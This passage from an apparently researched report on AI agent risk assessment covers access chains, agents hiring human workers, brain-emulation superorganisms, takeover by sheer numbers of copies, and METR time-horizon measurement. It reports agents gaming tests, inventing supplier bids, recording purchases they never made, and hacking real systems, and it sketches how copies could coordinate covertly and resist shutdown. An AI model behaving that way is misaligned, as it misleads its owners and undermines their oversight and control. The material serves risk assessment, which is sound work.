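| Payment card | Any seller that takes cards, up to the limit | Seconds to pay, days for delivery | Some refunds, but contracts may last years | None below the card limit | Yes: advertising, computing power, hired workers |
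| Owner and staff | The warehouse, the bank and the suppliers | Minutes to days | Depends on what they do | Their agreement, which may be a formality | Yes: new logins, a higher card limit |
| Hired strangers | Wherever someone will take the job | Hours to weeks, if at all | Often none for physical damage | Money and the worker's consent | Yes: equipment, goods, access to places |
| Machines | None directly, but orders can set a courier's van or a workshop's saw in motion | Days | Poor once the goods exist | A supplier's acceptance of the order | Seldom |

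The owner granted only three of these effectors. The assessor finds the rest by following the last column, adding whatever the agent could obtain with each effector, and repeating until the list stops growing. For example, the agent can use the email account and the card to open an account on a hiring site, then use that account to hire a person with a van. Marking the steps at which somebody could refuse helps the assessor find the chains with no such step, which need attention first.

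Mehta and Deshkumar found some apparent chains of this kind. An account named "Cursor Agent" advertised seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a programming tool. They warn that a developer using such a tool might not know about the advertisements. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and attracted 31 applicants. Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't rule out that a person was behind either account.

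The same chains make restrictions more effective than they look. If the owner limits the card to ten approved suppliers, the agent also loses its easiest way to hire strangers and rent computing power.

### Physical harm without a body

The inventory suggests that a program without a robot can do more than digital harm, because it can pay or persuade someone to do the physical part. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low, and paid a person to deliver more.

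An agent can cause this harm without a malicious plan. To save on warehouse rent, the furniture agent might hire two people for an afternoon to stack the boxed sheds higher. If they follow the instructions and nobody checks how much weight the floor or the lower boxes can bear, the stack could later fall on an employee. An agent following a malicious plan could also split a dangerous job into errands that each look innocent. Workers on RentAHuman see a task's description but not its purpose. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that filters for such sites must consider combinations of harmless-looking steps.

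So far, though, the hiring has worked badly. When Mehta and Deshkumar made their count, requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places advertised for workers. A $40 parcel pickup drew 30 applicants and still didn't get done, according to Landes in *Rent-a-Human*. An Ars Technica reporter spent two days looking for work on the site and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). The site's growth is also hard to judge. Semafor reports more than 11,000 job advertisements, but that figure may count places for workers instead, as the site's own February total seems to have done.

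The typical advertisement had 29 applicants, so a shortage of willing people doesn't seem to be the cause. The failures came mostly after people had offered to help, when requesters either never chose anyone or took the work and didn't pay. One of the two researchers applied for a small social media task and did it, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. The low rate of filled places therefore understates how much work people did.

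The need for trust therefore limits the agent. Unpaid workers will stop coming back, and an agent that can't visit the site has to rely on photographs and reports that a worker could fake. Cost matters more as the job grows. Almost any agent with a card can afford a $25 errand, but a plan that needs a hundred people for a month requires a lot of money, and each additional person might ask questions. Refusal protects best when the harm is visible in the task itself, and the people who stacked the sheds had no reason to refuse because their task looked harmless.

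These limits may weaken. RentAHuman's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists a laundromat managed by AI among its live projects, though this is the company's own account. Luna's shop is better evidence that agents can direct physical work, because a real company guarantees the wages and the staff know they will be paid. For now, an agent can get small physical jobs done fairly dependably if an organisation backs it, but only erratically if it acts alone.

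### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that analysts of AI's impact should look at power, "the ability to modify one's environment", instead of intelligence. A system's power depends on its own capabilities, the means it has to act on the world, and what people let it do with those means.

Narayanan and Kapoor would limit an agent's power with methods engineers already use. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it when it passes a set threshold, and designers can make its actions reversible. At the furniture firm, the card would work only with approved suppliers, advertising would stop at a daily limit, and the server would keep every old price so that changes could be undone.

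They are less keen on having a person approve every action, because either a less careful competitor wins the business or the reviewer tends to approve actions without checking them. An owner who has to approve forty emails a day, for example, will soon stop reading them. Google's guide does recommend user approval for any action that changes the user's data or is taken on the user's behalf. The two positions are compatible if the owner reserves approval for the few actions in the inventory that are both serious and hard to reverse.

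Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep most agents under fairly tight control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to close. They also want regulation to support these incentives. Their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, favours making society more resilient over extraordinary restrictions on AI companies.

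Their critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. This is good evidence that people start using AI quickly, but weaker evidence about how quickly they give it access, since a doctor who asks a chatbot for advice hasn't given it control of anything.

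The economic argument is more convincing. Each extra login saves the owner time today, while any harm comes only if something goes wrong. If a rival's agent can reorder stock at night without approval, the furniture firm will feel pressure to allow the same. Andon Labs went from a vending machine to whole shops and cafés in about a year, but it gives agents wide access as an experiment, so its example is weak evidence of how much access ordinary owners grant.

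The AI Futures Project accepts that limits on access are valuable while AI systems are near human level, but expects those limits to fail against much more capable systems. It compares the problem to espionage, where an agency with excellent computer security still has to worry about whether its staff are loyal.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about frequent, visible mistakes. An owner who receives a lorry-load of unwanted benches will lower the agent's card limit without a regulator's help. But owners get no such warning of rare disasters. If an agent has a one in a thousand chance each year of destroying the customer database, the owner will very probably see several years without an incident and conclude that the agent deserves more access. The assessor can counter this by comparing the inventory with the agent's activity every month and asking the owner to withdraw any permission the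 agent hasn't needed.

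## Comparing planning agents with emulated people

Suppose the furniture firm replaced its agent with an emulation, a software copy of an experienced shop manager's brain. The effectors would hardly change, but the assessor would know much more about the emulation in advance, because people have a lot of practice at judging shop managers.

Nobody can emulate a person yet, but the comparison is still useful because researchers worked out many of the arguments about dangerous software with emulations in mind. Some of the dangers arise because anyone who has the software can copy it and speed it up, and these apply to AI agents too. Others depend on whether the software started out as a person.

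### What an emulation would be

Most later work builds on the roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). The basic idea is to scan one brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. A simulation only has to produce the same outward results, whereas an emulation also has to reproduce their internal causes.

The distinction between simulation and emulation can be stated mathematically. Let x(t) be a system's state at time t, and I its inputs. The next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, from a matching starting state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if it also has the same f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

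Brains can't meet this definition strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference would eventually make the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a copy whose behaviour stays within the range expected of the original under the same disturbances.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent a plausible answer, while an emulation would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

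Engineers might be able to build an emulation without understanding how the brain produces intelligence. In principle, they need a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the rules for how each part responds to its neighbours. The furniture firm could then run a copy of the manager without knowing how the manager's judgement works, much as it now runs a language model without knowing how the model reaches its answers.

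### How far the technology has come

The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the largest whole-brain wiring map so far. The map covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many.

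Within days, hobbyists were posting videos of the virtual fly playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on one music track and didn't work on others. The map records how many connections link each pair of neurons, but leaves out the exact strength and delay of the connections and the electrical properties of the cells. Some useful results are possible without these details. Mineault describes a 2024 model that gave every neuron identical settings and still produced simple behaviours.

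A similar dispute had broken out in March 2026. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that works on brain emulation, the chief executive of Eon Systems seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* recounts that critics asked how the brain model controlled the body when it seemed to lack a spinal cord.

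Work on mammals is much further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. In a human sample of similar size, researchers had fully checked only 104 neurons. No one has recorded the individual firing of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, so there is little activity data for models to match.

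Cost is another obstacle. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. AI tools are reducing the cost of checking, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the total cost will approach $1 per neuron by 2030. Even at that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $86 billion.

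A map of a manager's brain and a snapshot of its activity would still not be enough to emulate the manager for a working week. The brain changes as it learns, through processes that take hours or days. These processes depend on chemistry that researchers cannot yet track in a living brain. Most current brain models keep the connections between neurons fixed, so they cannot form new memories. The 2026 analysis *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that human emulations will probably arrive after AI systems that match people.

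### Copies that act as one organism

The best-known argument about the danger of emulations comes from *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010). Shulman argued that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

The furniture firm could save a copy of the manager, rested and alert, at nine on a Monday morning. For each short job, it could run a fresh duplicate of that copy for an hour and then delete the duplicate. Every job would then get the manager's best hour of work. Shulman thought this might increase productivity severalfold on short tasks.

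The method works only if the copies accept deletion. Most people would presumably object, but some might not. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

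Frequent deletion would also keep the copies loyal. The firm could test the saved copy thoroughly, then delete each running copy before experience changed its values. A government could use the same method to staff its army and police with billions of copies of one tested person. That would make a coup by the army or police very unlikely and could make a dictatorship permanent.

Market pressure would spread the practice. If a skilled emulation earned more than it cost to run, owners would make more copies until wages fell to the price of the hardware. Then even a small advantage in productivity would let the self-sacrificing groups outbid everyone else. They could also take risks that other societies wouldn't. In one of Shulman's examples, a first strike would destroy an enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism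 could restore the lost members from saved copies once it had new hardware.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values take a lot of effort to maintain and are less necessary than they seem. In both biology and human organisations, members of small groups often share values closely, while members of larger groups do so much less. Even two copies of the manager with identical goals could fail to coordinate, for example if each assumed that the other had booked the lorry.

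Hanson also pointed out that deleting copies throws away their experience. If one copy spends six months with suppliers and another spends them on advertising, what they learned may be hard to merge. A firm that always restores the copy saved on Monday morning keeps the manager's loyalty but loses the new skills. Property rights, contracts and trade could bring most of the gains from coordination without this loss. Emulations could even agree before they were created that their lives would end when they could no longer pay for the hardware.

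Hanson is more convincing on whether a single group would take over the world, because the case for shared values doesn't explain why the group would keep growing to that size. But many threat models require only a much smaller group. Hanson accepts that workers copied from one intensely trained emulation would agree on values more easily, and a thousand cooperating copies inside one company could already do a great deal of damage.

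### Why the order of research matters

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the required technologies are developed. An emulation requires a scan, a working model of neurons, and enough computing power. If the computing power comes last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and everyone else will have time to adapt. If the neuron model comes last, cheap computers will already be available, and the first group to finish could run many fast copies almost immediately.

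This is why they thought brain emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while computers are slower. They also suggested, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. Open research appears to make emulation safer if operators can keep their computers secure, but it may make emulation more dangerous if computers are easy to break into.

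By this reasoning, the current order is not reassuring. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models, so computing power will keep growing while researchers collect the data.

It also matters whether brain emulation or AI comes first. At a 2019 workshop summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), the neuroscientist Randal Koene raised the possibility that brain research could reveal an insight that suddenly makes AI much more capable. He and Anders Sandberg concluded that this wouldn't necessarily happen, because copying a brain depends more on reproducing its small parts than on understanding its methods.

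The argument about order applies almost unchanged to AI agents. The furniture firm has already connected its server, card and email account to an agent of moderate ability. When the developer releases a stronger model, the firm can switch to it in minutes, and the new model will have all the same access from its first day. It would be safer to test the stronger model first and then increase its access.

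### The arithmetic of copies and speed

For both emulations and AI agents, the work that a group of copies does in a year, measured in person-years, is the number of copies multiplied by their speed relative to a person. For example, 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed do 100,000 person-years of work a year.

In one year, 1,000 copies running at 100 times ordinary speed would do 100,000 person-years of work, as would 100,000 copies at ordinary speed. Each fast copy would get the equivalent of 100 years of consecutive work, while each slower copy would get only one. The slower copies would be fine for answering customers' letters, but speed matters much more for a scientific problem where each step depends on the last.

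Speed also helps only with the part of a job that the software does. Suppose the manager needs ten days to introduce a new bench, one working and nine waiting for a sample. A copy that works 100 times faster still needs just over nine days. Extra copies won't shorten the wait either, although they can introduce other benches at the same time. And a thousand identical copies may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand different people.

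*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* roughly estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-type processors, mainly to hold the details of its connections in memory. The program has to update the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At 100 times human speed, that leaves one microsecond per update, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. The calculation alone takes about 11 microseconds, so the paper puts the practical limit at around five times human speed.

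A thousand emulations would need 20 million processors, based on the central estimate of 20,000 each. That is half the AI processors projected to exist worldwide at the end of 2026. At top speed the emulations would do 5,000 person-years of work a year, not 100,000. The processors for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading language model, so a thousand AI agents would need less hardware than one emulated person.

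These figures could change a lot if engineers found a way to compress emulations, and the analysis doesn't establish how far that could go. For now, the thousand copies in the example are realistic only for AI agents, and the hundredfold speed is realistic for some of their tasks. An agent may take two minutes to write a memo that takes a person several hours, but on a task it keeps getting wrong, working faster only produces more failures.

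### Where the two differ

An emulated manager asked to raise revenue would bring a lifetime of other goals to the job. The manager might dislike lying to customers and want the respect of colleagues, but might also want a pay rise or freedom. A planning agent's goals come from its training and its owner's instructions, and it has no life history against which an assessor could check them. Money and continued operation would be useful instrumental goals for either. The origins of their goals differ in kind, but this doesn't always make the emulation safer, because an emulated swindler would have human goals too.

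Planning agents and emulated people differ in skills by degree, but enough to change how an assessor should test them. A good shop manager can almost certainly remember a rule they wrote last month. Luna, the San Francisco shop agent, could find contractors but forgot its own policy on lateness. A person's success at a hard task is reasonable evidence that they can do easier ones. That inference is much less reliable for an agent, so the assessor has to test each important skill separately.

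The manager would also be easier to predict, at least at first. Former colleagues could tell the assessor how the manager behaves under pressure, and nobody can do that for a newly trained model. The gap narrows once testing begins, because staff can run similar tests on both. They could put a saved emulation through the same staged situation a hundred times, much as Anthropic reran its hacking incidents with one fact changed.

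Emulated people and planning agents also differ in how easily they can modify themselves. An emulation could try to improve itself by altering copies of its brain, but Shulman expected most such changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. Ben Goertzel, another speaker at the 2019 workshop, thought engineered AI was a much better route to self-improvement. An agent that can edit its own instructions, notes and tools can change its behaviour without changing the underlying model. Developers can also retrain the model, though they don't fully understand what it has learned.

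AI agents already have some of the features that Shulman imagined would help emulated people coordinate. Many start each task from the same saved model and keep nothing afterwards unless the scaffolding stores it, and a developer doesn't have to recruit models that are willing to be deleted. Hanson's objection applies here too, because an agent that starts afresh also loses what it learned. But identical copies don't always have the same goal. If two rival furniture firms use the same model, each firm's copy works to raise that firm's revenue. The copies differ in degree from emulated people, whose loyalty to one another would depend on how they felt about being copied.

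Either system could use the firm's effectors directly. For an emulation, however, engineers would first have to convert its brain activity into movement or speech, and information from the outside world into signals the brain can use. An agent already outputs text and commands, so it has an advantage in setting prices or sending emails, but the difference is only one of degree and would shrink with better engineering.

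The moral difference between planning agents and emulated people is harder to classify. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma and tries to make her safe by confining her, surveilling her and changing her goals. If Emma has interests, each of these measures could wrong her. Bradley and Saad apply the same concern to advanced near-future AI systems, and hold that a system merits moral consideration if it has a non-negligible chance of having interests.

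The case that a faithful emulation has interests rests on its likeness to a human brain. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people should treat virtual animals. Such an analogy gives much less guidance about a language model, which has no biological original. On present evidence, emulations and AI agents therefore differ in degree, in how likely they are to have interests. The difference would become one of kind if researchers established that AI agents have no experiences at all.

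An assessor can usually accept pausing or deleting the furniture agent as a safeguard, but deleting an emulated manager might amount to killing a person. A safety plan that relied on frequently deleting emulations would need the consent of the person emulated, and perhaps of each copy.

### Ordinary ability in very large numbers

These differences might not matter much if numbers alone could make AI systems dangerous. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems would be dangerous even if none of them were more capable than a person. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky estimated that the hardware used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. If the copies shared a hostile goal, they would be a large, well-coordinated population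 that people had connected to the economy.

The reasoning about training and running costs is sound, and Bradley and Saad apply it to both emulations and near-term AI. The figure of several hundred million agents is less certain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* assumes 8 to 16 processors per instance, which would let the world's projected stock at the end of 2026 run 2.5 to 5 million instances. One instance can usually handle many requests at once, so the number of agents at work could be much higher. Several hundred million still looks high for current hardware, but even a few million would outnumber the staff of almost any organisation.

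Even with many copies, a threat model still needs its other parts. The copies would have to pursue the same harmful goal, communicate without anyone noticing, and keep their access to the hardware while people tried to switch it off. A million furniture agents that each overcharge their own customers would do great damage, but without coordination their frauds would remain separate. Karnofsky's argument does show that an assessor shouldn't wait for signs of superhuman intelligence. It applies equally to emulated people, which weakens the idea that software is safe because it is only human-level.

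### When the emulated person changes

The contrast is also weaker than it looks because an emulated person may not stay the person everyone knew. One reason is errors in the copying. Antidepressants can change how people process emotions, and a single small genetic variation can affect how they think, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might resemble the manager after months on an unknown drug. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* warns that the result could be someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

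Even a perfect copy of a person would be in a situation no human has faced. It could meet a thousand copies of itself and wait what felt like weeks for a customer to reply, and nobody knows how a person would cope with this over years. The people around it might come to depend on it so heavily that they stopped questioning its decisions. History gives little reason to expect that a decent person would stay decent with that much power.

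Selection would make the change larger. If employers preferred emulations that accept deletion and never tire of repetitive work, such emulations would soon make up most of the population, even if few people are like that. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn told the 2019 workshop that there might be highly capable emulations that aren't quite human, and asked what would happen if giving up some of their humanity brought an advantage. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon described emulation as an unstable resting point that might still help people build safe AI.

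So the emulated manager's past is good evidence of how it will behave on its first day, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave in its tenth year. An assessor would need to repeat the tests over time, as with an AI agent whose developer keeps updating the model.

### Do language models inherit human motives?

AI agents may also be more human than the contrast suggests, because most of them run on language models trained on human writing. A model trained on millions of accounts of greed, loyalty and revenge may have learned to act on these motives as well as describe them. If so, knowledge of human motives would help predict how agents behave.

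Some recent agent behaviour looks like that of people under pressure. In the *Claude Coke* simulation from 2026, pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, which resembles how a gambler behaves after losing. Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids in its vending test, as a salesperson with a demanding target might. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also argues that models trained on human writing already contain a rich picture of human values.

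Each of these observations has another explanation. An agent with no human feelings could invent a bid because the plan with the fake bid scored higher, and trying a new tool may be sensible when the old ones are losing money. Knowing human values also doesn't mean a model shares them, since, as discussed earlier, what models say about forgery differs from what they do.

The diary example from 2025 also gives reason for doubt. Even if a model imitates one writer well, the writing contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A library by millions of writers contains much more information, but no single mind produced it, so there is none to recover. The model could learn to write like an honest shopkeeper and like a dishonest one, and later training would influence which one it usually imitates with customers.

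Some of the failures are also hard to explain as human behaviour. Vendo, the agent that took orders from journalists, recorded purchases it hadn't made. A person might do this to hide their laziness, but nothing in the case suggests that Vendo had anything to hide. When Claude Mythos 5 was attacking a real company's systems, its behaviour barely changed as the signs that the systems were real became clearer, whereas most human professionals would have worried about a criminal record.

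A better test would change something that matters to people but not to the agent's task. The assessor could give the furniture agent two suppliers with the same prices and delivery times, one of whom has been rude to it. If the agent repeatedly chose the polite one, that would suggest it had learned something like resentment, or at least a habit of acting it out. Even the habit alone would help the assessor predict the agent's behavior. If the rudeness didn't affect its choices, the assessor would have less reason to expect gratitude or guilt from it either.

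On this evidence, human motives are a good source of ideas for tests, such as whether an agent under pressure cuts corners as a person would. But it would be unwise to trust an agent on the assumption that it also has the shame or fear of punishment that usually stops people from going further.

### What an assessor can reuse

Someone assessing the furniture agent can start with several questions from the work on emulations, all of which concern software that people can copy, whatever is inside it.

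- **How many copies could run, and how fast?** The owner may think of the agent as one assistant, but the firm's account may allow fifty at once. The card limit should apply to all of them together.
- **Who controls the saved copy?** Anyone who steals the files of a trained model, or of an emulation, can start a workforce of their own.
- **What would make the copies cooperate?** Shared instructions and a shared notebook matter more than the fact that the copies are identical.
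- **What will a stronger version be able to reach on its first day?** The owner can withdraw access before an upgrade and restore it after new tests.

The assessor needs fresh evidence about the agent's goals, its individual skills, its reaction to unfamiliar situations, and whether anything that normally keeps an employee honest also works on it. For example, the owner can threaten a human manager with dismissal or the police, and could probably threaten an emulated one with being switched off. The assessor has to test whether a threat has any effect on the agent, and the result may change with the next model.

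## Testing long-range planning and strategic skill

The furniture agent would have to keep a plan going through hundreds of small steps to overcharge customers for months without the owner noticing. Driving a competitor out of business would also require it to cope with the competitor changing its own plans in response. An agent can be good at long projects and still be easy to outwit, so the assessor needs evidence about each skill. The best-known measurements cover long projects, mostly in software.

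### How to measure a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the most widely cited figures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. **Time skilled people.** METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
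2. **Run the agent.** The agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. **Read off the horizons.** The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

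The curve has the form p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points make b about 0.8, so the curve predicts success on roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

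The horizon describes how hard a task is, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work unattended. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR looks for work like debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

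The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is an average across tasks, so a model may succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help it only on the tasks with mixed results.

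### Longer horizons, weaker measurements

Agents have improved so quickly that METR ran short of long tasks to test them on. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the recently enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already solved most of it.

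In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so solving one more of them would raise the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. The shorter tasks do little to show where a model that solves nearly all of them starts to fail. METR therefore stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours, though it thought the tasks could still identify a much more capable model.

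Longer tasks take more skilled work to create. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, not counting failed attempts. Partly for this reason, METR and the research group Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a test in which agents recreate existing programs. In April 2026, METR reported that agents could complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including the recreation of a 16,000-line codebase. These results are impressive, but an existing program gives the agent an unusually clear target.

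In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its main measurements (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year. However, most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so "a week" is partly a judgement of how long the work would take.

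A steadily doubling time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean steady improvement in skill. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's 228 tasks using results from 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

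Cheating can distort the result even more than a shortage of tasks. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The lower figure is about the same as Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

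Neither figure is a good estimate of what the model can do. The higher one counts the tasks it cheated on as successes, while the lower one counts them all as failures, even though the model might have completed some of them honestly. The assessor could learn more by fixing the faults in the test and running it again. The cheating also belongs in the assessor's notes on propensity, since an agent that games a coding test might also game a sales target.

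### The arithmetic of reliability

An agent's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, overstates the length of job a firm can safely delegate to it. A firm wouldn't keep a bookkeeper who got half the invoices wrong. Reliability matters more as a plan gets longer. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failed step ruins the plan, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability p^n.

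| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent whose success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9% would look only slightly better on any single step, but it could handle plans ten times as long with the same chance of success. This is one reason an agent might seem harmless for a long time and then quickly become capable of long plans.

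Real tasks don't follow this formula exactly. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but METR measured 25, probably because some short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to their length. The gap is proportionally larger at 99% success, where the constant-risk formula gives a horizon of about two minutes and the type of curve METR uses gives about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could badly distort the result.

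The table also assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a mistake uncorrected, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. An assessor who counts only mistakes could therefore badly underestimate an agent that checks its work.

Some mistakes can't be repaired. Suppose ten of the hundred steps are irreversible, such as sending an email or signing a contract, and the agent can still fix nine out of ten mistakes on the other steps. Its chance of success then falls from 90% to about 83%. Mistakes can also share a cause. If the furniture agent treats saved dollar prices as pounds, it may get every order wrong, and checking each order won't help if it makes the same currency mistake again.

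METR's time horizons already reflect some ability to fix mistakes, because the agent can run its code, see that it fails and try again. An agent running a business gets much less feedback. For example, a supplier who has stopped trusting the firm may quote a higher price next time, and the agent might never find out why.

An agent's low reliability protects people less when the agent can easily try again after failing. A plan with a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred independent attempts. An agent can resend a fraudulent invoice that most recipients ignore at almost no cost, whereas an attempt to take over the firm's bank account would probably alert the owner the first time it failed. For each threat model, the assessor should ask how many attempts the agent would get before somebody intervened.

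### Clean tests and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that software can check. Ordinary work is messier, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents' scores also fall substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents performed on real work assigned by the company's researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, between March and October, the agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

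A curve like METR's, drawn through the two October figures, has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, far below a working week. The 80% horizon on the same curve would be about 16 minutes. This matches Ramez Naam's adjusted estimate for OpenAI, as Faisal reports it, and the corresponding estimate for Google is nine minutes. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates based on METR's data are 33 times longer than the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times longer than at Google.

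Naam is right that test scores don't translate directly to real work, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The comparison relies on horizons predicted from a general index of AI capability, and some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible for anyone. The task times also come from people with different levels of background knowledge. METR's professionals start with little, like new employees, so they may need a whole day for a task that an OpenAI researcher who knows the code would finish in two hours. This difference could explain some of the apparent gap.

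The type of work may matter as much as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

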